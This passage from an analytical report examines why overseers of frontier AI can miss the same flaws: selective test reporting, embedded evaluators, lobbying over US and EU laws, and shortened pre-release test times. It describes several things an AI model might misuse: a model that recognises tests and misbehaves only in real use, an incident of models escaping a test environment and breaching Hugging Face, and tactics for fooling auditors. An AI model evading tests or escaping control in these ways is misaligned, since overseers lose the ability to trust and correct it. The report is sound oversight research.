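The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. In the constructed example, each overseer missed 10% of dangerous flaws. Now suppose that a single honestly conducted run of a test misses a flaw 10% of the time, and that runs are independent. Suppose also that the developer can repeat the test and hand over only the most favourable result, and that three evaluators judge the model.

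| What the evaluators use | Chance that all three miss the flaw |
|---|---|
| Each runs its own test | 0.1% |
| All read one unselected result | 10% |
| All read the best of five results | 41% |
| All read the best of 27 results | 94% |

In the last three rows, beta is one even if the evaluators never communicate, because they all read the same result. Selection also raises the miss rate. An analyst who correctly treated the evaluators as completely dependent, but took the 10% miss rate from honest tests, would underestimate the chance that they all miss by a factor of nine.

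The 94% is an upper estimate, because repeating a fixed set of questions on one model gives similar answers each time, so real developers would gain less from repetition. The count of 27 comes from a popularity ranking, and nobody appears to have published a comparable count for safety tests.

### When silence counts as bad news

Economists study this problem with disclosure games, in which one side holds evidence that it can show or withhold but cannot fake. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the central result in 1981, which is that concealment fails if the other side knows the evidence exists.

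Suppose that each developer has run a safety test, that everyone knows this, and that each score is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60 or 80. If no developer disclosed its score, overseers would assume the average, 50. Developers with 60 or 80 would therefore do better by disclosing. Silence would then mean 20 or 40, so overseers would assume 30, and developers with 40 would disclose too. Only developers with 20 would stay silent, and overseers could infer their score.

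Now suppose that half of all developers never ran the test, and that overseers can't tell which. A silent developer may simply have nothing to show. If developers with 20 or 40 stay silent, overseers should assume

(0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 30) / 0.75 = 43.

The 0.5 stands for developers without a result and the 0.25 for those hiding one. A developer with a result of 40 does slightly better by keeping quiet, and a developer with 20 does much better. Developers with 60 or 80 still disclose, so the process stops there. Ronald Dye described this kind of partial concealment in 1985.

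Which results developers disclose depends on how confident overseers are that a result exists. If 90% of developers have run the test, those with a result of 40 disclose it and only those with a result of 20 withhold it. Overseers then assume a value of 29 for any developer that stays silent. Overseers can therefore reduce concealment by learning which tests developers have run, even if they don't see the results.

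Most AI evaluation resembles the second example, because outsiders rarely know how many versions a developer tried, which tests it ran or how often it repeated them. A few results are closer to the first example, such as scores on a standard benchmark that every rival publishes, because a missing score is easy to notice.

Developers may also face little penalty for leaving out safety information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. About a quarter had no fields specific to safety, and a model's popularity was almost unrelated to how much its documentation covered governance topics. If users treated missing information as a bad sign, one might expect poorly documented models to be downloaded less. This is weak evidence,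 however, because people choose models for many reasons and the study measured coverage by counting keywords.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold test results, because some could help criminals and others reveal commercial plans. A developer can therefore withhold a bad result without its silence revealing the result, as in the second example, where some developers never ran the test. Someone who sees the withheld material can restore the conditions of the first example by stating whether it matters. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, did this in early 2026 when it assessed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

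### What evaluators may see and publish

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface before release. OpenAI says it has supported such tests since the launch of GPT-4. In these tests, the developer chooses which version evaluators test and which documents they receive with it.

In 2026 some evaluators began working inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early trials. In March one METR employee tested part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators could not query the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly.

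Later arrangements are broader. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

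| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and four assessors | Charnock and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Within an agreed scope | Equal to that of staff doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
| Publication | By METR | By each assessor | By the evaluator, in detail, at least quarterly |
| Developer's control | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redaction of confidential material, requests for delay | Narrow redactions, with a note from the evaluator if they affect the conclusions |

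Payment is harder to compare. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but they can lack independence in other ways. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its access at will. The essay also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on the developer if it needs access to do its work, so the threat of losing access could influence it much as the threat of losing a client influenced Gujarat's auditors.

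Embedding lets METR look for results that Anthropic did not offer, but Anthropic can still select evidence through redactions. A regulator, a customer or another evaluator sees only what METR publishes, so one redaction hides the same information from all of them. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR's access has already had some effect on what outsiders learn. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the report, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was true, but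 it left out how close the estimate was to two.

An agreed scope also gives the developer some choice over what assessors see, because they won't see flaws outside it. Four assessors with separate scopes add little redundancy, because at most one of them could catch any given flaw. If their scopes overlap and each can examine the raw evidence, a flaw goes undetected only if all of them miss it.

METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its methods are an ordinary coupling factor. Giving a second organisation the same access would help with honest mistakes as well as concealment. Repeatable tests would also help, since a lucky score tends to disappear on a second run. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeatable tests matter, along with access and expertise.

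### A benchmark for gaming repeated audits

Evaluators who stay for months face a developer that can learn when and how they look. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a single number, between 0 and 1, in each of 12 rounds. The rounds stand for six years of half-yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In some rounds an auditor learns the true number and raises an alarm if the gap between it and the report exceeds a statistical margin of

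1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n),

where m is the reported number and n is the size of the sample behind it.

The company can use one of five tactics: report old figures, always add 0.05, report the highest of five estimates, add 0.05 while shrinking the sample, or add 0.05 only in rounds it knows the auditor will skip. The auditor can use one of five policies: a single audit, an audit every third round, audits in four random rounds, regular audits with a minimum sample size, or audits that become more frequent after a suspicious gap. The table shows three of the tactics against three of the policies.

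| Tactic | Every third round | With a minimum sample | More frequent after suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always add 0.05 | Alarm at first audit | Alarm at first audit | Alarm at first audit |
| Add 0.05 and shrink the sample | No alarm | Alarm at first audit | No alarm |
| Add 0.05 only in unaudited rounds | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

The second tactic works because a smaller sample widens the margin of error. With a reported value of 0.5, cutting the sample from 1,000 to 100 raises the margin from 0.031 to 0.098, so a gap of 0.05 now falls within it. More frequent audits don't help, because each uses the same wide margin. A minimum sample size solves this, but it would also flag an honest company with few cases to report.

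The third tactic works only if the audit schedule is public. When Burnat and Davidson kept four random audit dates secret, in every run the auditor caught a company that always added 0.05. It also caught a company that tried to guess the dates and reported honestly only on the dates it guessed.

The benchmark has a single auditor, but the result about schedules extends to several. If three auditors all check the same four published rounds, eight of the 12 remain safe for cheating. If each picks four rounds independently, an average of 3.6 remain, and secrecy stops the company from knowing which. Evaluators who all arrive just before a product launch resemble the first arrangement. (Launch dates can also shorten the time available for tests.)

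These results show how particular tactics defeat particular policies. They can't show which tactic a company would choose or how common any of them is, because all the data are synthetic and the simulated company has no profits or penalties, never learns and doesn't react when the auditor catches it. Burnat and Davidson also chose some values so that the tactics would work. The simulation leaves out the possibility that a real company facing secret audits would report honestly.

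### When the model itself adapts

The model under test may also behave strategically. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) give an example in which evaluators start with even odds that a model has harmful aims. If such a model misbehaved at random in 1% of tasks, passing 1,000 tests would cut the odds to less than 1 in 20,000. But if it can recognise tests and misbehaves only in real use, it will pass every time, and the odds stay even. The lower odds depend on a fixed failure rate, which common-cause models also assume. Extra evaluators with recognisable tests would all see the same good behaviour, and the developer might also be misled. Disclosure rules can't solve this, because the developer may have no bad result to disclose.

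### Estimating selection without a count

Before April 2025, an analyst of the leaderboard could see the published scores and their margins of error. Anyone who treated each score as one random draw would have inferred no upward bias. The policy on unreleased models was public, so a careful analyst could have suspected selection, and the formula for the best of several draws was well known. But applying it required the number of versions, which the developer chose and Arena kept private. The problem is worse for safety tests because, without a record of the tests run and the results withheld, past data cannot be used to estimate how often selective reporting causes joint misses.

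There is moderate evidence that developers responded to incentives. Meta tested its 27 versions in the month before a major launch, when a high rank was worth most, and it entered a version customised to please voters. But a developer also has the most versions to compare just before a launch, and Singh and colleagues sampled private tests for only three months, too short a period to show what Meta did at other times. The case is evidence of selecting for a high rank, but not that anyone hid a dangerous flaw.

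A disclosure game would have predicted the direction of the bias but not its size, because it implies that developers withhold weak results when nobody can tell how many results exist. Ordinary statistics estimate the size well once the number of versions is known, so the two methods work best together. Adversarial risk analysis could combine them by assigning probabilities to the possible numbers of versions, based on what a developer stands to gain. An attacker–defender model fits public audit schedules better, because the company sees the auditor's plan before it acts.

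Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden versions there would have to be before chance could plausibly explain a published lead, which doesn't require predicting the developer's behaviour. An overseer could do the same calculation for a safety result. If a test misses a flaw 10% of the time, a flawed model has a better than even chance of passing at least once in seven hidden runs. If the test misses one flaw in 1,000, the chance is only 2.7% after 27 hidden runs.

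## Lobbying over frontier AI laws in the United States and the European Union

Developers can choose which test results to publish partly because few laws require them to publish the rest. Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York, Washington and Brussels have debated rules for AI developers, and many of the same companies have lobbied in all four places. If those companies can weaken several laws at once, the regulators share a cause of failure even though they have separate staff and legal powers.

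### Five measures from proposal to outcome

| Measure | Main supporters | Main opponents | Main changes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Safety groups, some leading AI researchers, Elon Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta, investors, some academics | No new state agency, weaker penalties | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Safety groups, Anthropic | Technology trade groups | No compulsory outside audits | In force since January 2026 |
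| New York's RAISE Act | Safety groups | Investors, technology trade groups | Top fine cut from $30 million to $3 million, no ban on unsafe releases | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Federal override of state AI laws | White House, investors, some developers | State lawmakers, safety and privacy groups | From a ten-year ban on state rules to a bill that keeps the stronger ones | Not law |
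| Delay of duties under the EU AI Act | European Commission, many companies | Digital-rights groups | Some duties postponed by 12 to 16 months | In force since July 2026 |

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophes. In July 2024 Anthropic sent lawmakers a letter listing the changes it wanted. Wiener made several of them in August and said publicly that he was addressing the concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. None of the other measures has such clear evidence that a request changed the text.

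Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Opponents had made similar arguments, but his veto message does not show whether he found them convincing or gave in to pressure.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. A July 2025 draft would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the version Newsom signed in September left them out. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 before she signed it in December. Industry groups had lobbied for a weaker bill, though companies also had a reasonable case for following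 one set of rules in both states.

Federal preemption would cancel state AI laws and block new ones. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. President Donald Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override state AI laws that conflict with them. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state laws.

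Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but the legislature had already postponed the original law in 2025. That law covered decisions such as hiring and lending rather than frontier models as such.

In Congress, the proposed override of state AI laws became narrower. A June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft. Seven weeks later, its two sponsors introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from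 imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, after the Democrats won the House, one sponsor published a revision that would let states keep any law stronger than the federal one.

### The European delay

The EU AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026). The delay took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The duties now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

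In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had called for a broader delay, a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models. The rules for those models, which include frontier models, took effect on schedule the following month, so the delay did not affect the part of the act that matters most for frontier developers.

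In *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back*, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) compared the Commission's proposals for several digital laws with industry lobbying papers. Seven of the eight major changes were close to what large technology companies wanted, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026). The comparison starts from changes the Commission proposed, so it can't show how many industry requests the Commission rejected. Some matches are also loose. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take disproportionate effort, while the Commission proposed letting companies refuse when people abuse the right to make such requests.

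The delay also had a practical reason. Companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following technical standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates. Lobbyists who warned that the standards would be late were right, and the missing standards would have been a good reason for a delay even without lobbying.

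### Interviews, public comments and spending

Early research on regulatory capture in AI policy relied on expert opinion. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how industry might influence US policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems lawmakers discuss), 13 direct advocacy, 10 influence over academics, and nine control of information. The interviews provide a useful list of channels, but they can't show how often any of these channels changed a decision. They also took place before the industry's large election campaigns.

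In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal consultations about AI, leaving out very short comments and mass mailings. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. A typical business comment cited about four sources. Among comments of the same length, civil society groups and universities cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and universities cited research papers about eight times as often. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies did.

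Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through public comments alone. But citations are a poor measure of the information that only developers have, because a company that describes its own unpublished tests may cite nothing and still tell officials something they could not learn elsewhere. The study also could not test whether comments influenced rules, because many of the consultations had not led to any rules. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 earlier federal rules, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

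Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker quoted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* by Stan (2026). One network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

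The biggest fight between the Leading the Future and Public First networks was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Both networks then became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest bet on a close race, $4.8 million for a Senate candidate in South Carolina, also failed.

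The digital industry's annual spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). These figures cover all digital laws, so they don't show how much companies spent lobbying on the AI Act.

### Capture, information and abuse of power

Lobbying can serve the public because a developer knows how its models work and what a rule would cost, and lawmakers usually know neither. Dropping a new agency from SB 1047 may have weakened the bill, or it may have removed an expensive body that duplicated the work of others. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the delay postponed this problem without fixing it. On that view, companies were right to complain, and the delay did too little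 to address their complaints.

A company's support for a rule is not a better guide. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for one use. Each can make the product safer. Suppose they split the revenue equally, each earns 1 for every unit of safety in the final product, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. With no rules, each adds 0.5 units, so the product's safety is 1.0 and each makes a profit of 1.0 − 0.5² = 0.75.

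If a law requires the specialist to bring the product up to 0.9, the developer can leave all the work to the specialist. The developer then earns 0.9, the specialist earns 0.9 − 0.9² = 0.09, and the product is less safe than with no law. If the law instead requires 0.55 from the developer and 1.1 from the finished product, each earns about 0.80 and the product is safer than with no law. The developer would gain from either law, so its support for a law doesn't show whether that law would make the product safer. The result also counts against a common argument from SB 1047's opponents that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI and not the models.

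Safety groups lobby too. They sponsored SB 1047, and Public First outspent its rival in the Bores race. Some of their allies have commercial interests. For example, a developer that already tests carefully may gain from rules that cost its competitors more. Capitol Releases reports that Fathom, which promotes private verifiers of AI safety, endorsed the FRONTIER Act. The bill would create work for such verifiers. None of this shows that their arguments are wrong, but lawmakers should check the evidence from both sides in the same way.

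In *Law Proofing the Future*, legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues that new laws are often the greater danger, because rules for particular technologies tend to favor the largest companies, which help write them, and let officials enforce them selectively. He prefers general laws against fraud and negligence. Those laws apply mostly after harm has occurred, a serious weakness if the harm could exceed what a company can pay. But his warning about selective enforcement applies to any regulator that can block a model's release, because officials could use that power against a company they dislike.

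### When a lost law becomes an oversight failure

Vetoing, delaying or weakening AI legislation is a political decision, and it may be a good one. It contributes to a joint miss only if a dangerous flaw gets past the remaining overseers and the lost provision would probably have led someone to catch it. Suppose a model causes serious harm through a flaw that its developer's own team overlooked. Dropping the audits from SB 53 was part of the failure if a routine outside audit would have found the flaw, but not if no test available at the time could have. Developers may also contract with outside evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, which would partly make up for the lost audits.

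Losing an overseer is also a different event from an overseer's failure. In the constructed example, before the developer began to influence anyone, three overseers each missed 10% of flaws with a beta of 0.1, and about 11 flaws in 1,000 got past all of them. If the legislature never creates the regulator, two overseers remain, and the joint miss rate is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09² = 0.018,

or 18 in 1,000. Beta has not changed. An analyst who looked only at how strongly the overseers' failures were correlated would overlook the loss.

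### A simple lobbying contest

Economists often model lobbying as a contest, using a formula that Gordon Tullock made popular in 1980. If the industry spends x and its opponents spend y, the industry's chance of winning is

x / (x + y).

Let V be what winning is worth to the industry and W what it is worth to the opponents. Each side keeps spending until another dollar would raise the expected value of its prize by only a dollar. For the industry, this happens when

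V × y / (x + y)² = 1,

and for the opponents when W × x / (x + y)² = 1. Dividing one equation by the other gives x/y = V/W, so the industry wins with probability V/(V + W). If V is 30 and W is 10, the industry spends about 5.6, its opponents spend about 1.9, and the industry wins 75% of the time.

Total spending is a poor guide to who will win, because doubling both sides' spending leaves the odds unchanged. The formula would have given Bores a 65% chance of winning his race. He lost, but one defeat can't refute the formula. Money also matters less when voters dislike its source. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the general election.

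Splitting the decision among three states can leave total lobbying spending unchanged. If each state's law costs the industry a third as much, and matters a third as much to its opponents, both sides spend a third as much in each state. The industry still wins 75% of the time in each state, but it wins in all three only 42% of the time.

Lobbying costs the industry much more if a single strict law is enough to change what a developer does everywhere. A developer that has to publish a safety framework for California will probably use the same one in Texas, so the industry gains little unless it wins in every state. Suppose the industry's opponents have 6 to spend and the industry wants a 75% chance of complete success. It must spend 18 in a single federal contest. If the opponents put 2 into each of three states, the industry needs about a 91% chance of winning each one, which costs almost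 20 per state and 60 in total.

A federal override brings the price back down to 18. To make it as expensive as winning in three states, the opponents would have to spend 20 in Washington, more than three times their budget. The industry can also keep trying, and if each attempt at an override has a 20% chance of success, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five succeeds. Supporters of state laws can try again too, as Wiener did with SB 53, but a successful override would undo all their victories at once.

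The effect of a federal override also depends on its type. A ceiling cancels any stricter state law, while a floor cancels only weaker ones. The table still gives the industry a 75% chance of winning in each legislature and treats the results as independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that no strong law survives |
|---|---|
| Three states, no federal law | 42% |
| Federal law as a ceiling | 75% |
| Federal law as a floor | 32% |

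Under a ceiling, only the federal contest matters, whereas under a floor the industry has to win in Washington and in all three states. Bullock (2026) reached a similar judgement about the June draft in *Congress Should Do Something*, calling it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but he thought that its override of state laws would make it do more harm than good. The table leaves out one advantage of a strong ceiling, which is that it would apply in states that would never pass a strong law of their own. Unlike a floor, a ceiling also limits how far a hostile or overzealous state can go.

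### Defeats followed by laws elsewhere

Several defeats for AI regulation were followed by action elsewhere. Newsom's veto preceded both New York's bill and California's second attempt. Trump revoked the previous administration's main AI order in January 2025, and two states passed frontier AI laws that year. About a week after Trump issued his order against state AI laws, Hochul signed the RAISE Act, saying that New York was building on California's framework while the federal government lagged behind. Her statement is direct evidence that inaction in one place encouraged action in another, although politicians also have other reasons to describe their decisions that way.

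If the effect is real, legislatures' failures to act are negatively correlated. Suppose two legislatures each fail to act half the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail 25% of the time. If one legislature's failure cuts the other's chance of failing to 20%, both fail 10% of the time. As with the overseers who had different strengths, no value of beta can produce a joint failure rate below 25%.

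Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act requires outside audits, and both rely mainly on published safety frameworks. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS describes an emerging consensus around such frameworks, even while federal officials oppose state laws. According to ArcaMax, the June federal draft would also have required frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. SB 53 uses the same threshold. Large developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily before the laws required them. The similarity between the laws may reflect good practice, industry influence or lawmakers copying one another. Whatever the reason, several states could miss the same flaw if developers' frameworks don't cover it.

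Federal agencies tend to change policy together because they answer to one president. After the change of administration in 2025, the government's AI testing center shifted towards standards and innovation, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* by Mehta (2026). Neither the center nor the export-control bureau can require developers to report AI incidents. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission began opposing state AI laws. An election is therefore a common cause for these agencies, even if no company lobbied them.

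A common cause, such as a public demonstration of danger, can also make many overseers more vigilant at once. According to Bullock, White House officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI began to take them seriously after April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unusual ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### What the record would have predicted

By the end of 2024, one major frontier safety bill had reached a US governor, and he had vetoed it. A standard rule for estimating probabilities from very few cases adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. From that one veto, it gives a two-thirds chance that the next bill would fail and only a one-in-six chance that the next two would both become law, which they did. One case is far too little data for any stochastic model, and nobody has enough to estimate a beta for legislatures. The European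 delay was easier to foresee, since by August 2025 the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for work that companies needed in order to comply.

The evidence that lobbying changed the text of bills is strong for the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 and moderate for the RAISE Act. The evidence that it caused Newsom's veto or the EU delay is weaker, because officials had other plausible reasons. Many of the same companies and investors lobbied in several places, but they disagreed with one another, and their biggest request, a federal override of state laws, had failed by December 2026. No public evidence links any of these decisions to a dangerous flaw that overseers missed, so this case concerns the strength of oversight rather than several overseers missing the same flaw.

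A contest model would have predicted that the industry would turn to Washington once states began to pass laws, which a beta factor cannot predict. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, after the Senate rejected the ten-year ban and while bills were advancing in California and New York. The contest model would have been worse at predicting who would win, because it leaves out voters' reactions to the spending. Adversarial risk analysis could include those reactions and treat the industry as several actors with different aims, which fits the split between Anthropic and OpenAI's president. An attacker–defender model suits the choice of where to lobby, since state laws are public. The revised FRONTIER Act would make Washington a less attractive target, because weakening the federal law would no longer free a developer from California's.

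## Release deadlines and the time allowed for AI safety tests

California's and New York's frontier AI laws rely on safety frameworks that developers write themselves, and neither law sets a minimum period for outside tests. A developer's release date therefore largely determines how long each reviewer has to look for flaws.

### How long evaluators have had

OpenAI allowed about six months to test GPT-4, which it released in 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that staff and outside groups had recently had only days for their evaluations (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). One tester called this "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

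miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists more exact figures, taken from evaluators' own statements in METR's reports and in system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model. An AI model drafted the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
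| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
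| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures don't show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose during 2025, while the British institute had less time with Opus 4.6 than with either earlier Claude model. Many developers publish no durations, so these figures may not be typical. The time allowed also depends on which tests one counts. Outside testers had GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch and kept working for six weeks after it, but other tests could still have been rushed through in a single week.

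The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Only GPT-5 came close, because METR received a first version four weeks before release.

Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of one release date limiting several reviewers. The British institute had three working days and its US counterpart had one week. Apollo Research received a first version 12 days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. That left one fewer reviewer who might have caught a flaw, although Apollo did not miss a flaw in the usual sense, and readers of the system card can take its refusal as a warning.

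### Automated tests and earlier versions

OpenAI explained the shorter testing periods by saying that automation had made its tests faster and that the earlier versions its testers checked were essentially the same as the released ones.

The first point has some support. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for ways past the filters meant to stop people from using Claude to make biological weapons. In October 2026, Anthropic judged that the system had met its goal of matching or beating all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding such weaknesses. That was Anthropic's own assessment of one kind of test, and it gives little reason to think that automation can shorten tests of how a model behaves over weeks of work.

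Testing earlier versions gives reviewers more time, but they can't find flaws that first appear in later versions. If 5% of dangerous flaws first appear after the version all the reviewers tested, the joint miss rate can't fall below 5%, however much time they had.

Testing the final version of a model is too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Extra time also helps little if nobody has a test for the flaw. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that outside evaluation is expanding while many questions remain about the state of the science.

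Still, Anthropic's experience suggests that haste lowers quality. The haste came from its first safety policy, which required new evaluations every three months, rather than from a product launch. Anthropic (2026) records in the policy's update log that one round finished three days late, which let staff improve their methods, and that the company then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do).

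### Framework clauses about rivals

Developers' safety frameworks also cover how to respond when a competitor is less careful. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

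The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, it argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Two of its commitments can require a delay. Both concern models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress:

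- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

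Neither applies when a careless competitor is close behind. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing but does not promise to. If it goes ahead mainly because other developers' models make its own contribution to the danger relatively small, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and stayed more protective than that developer. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

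These clauses concern safeguards in general and don't mention test periods, but they show that both companies expected competition to affect how careful they could be.

### Who sets the deadline

A deadline can come from an outside event, such as a legal date or a customer's fixed schedule. None of the launches in the table is known to have had a deadline of this kind. In the Korean cable case, by contrast, the schedule for finishing reactors put pressure on everyone who had to approve the parts.

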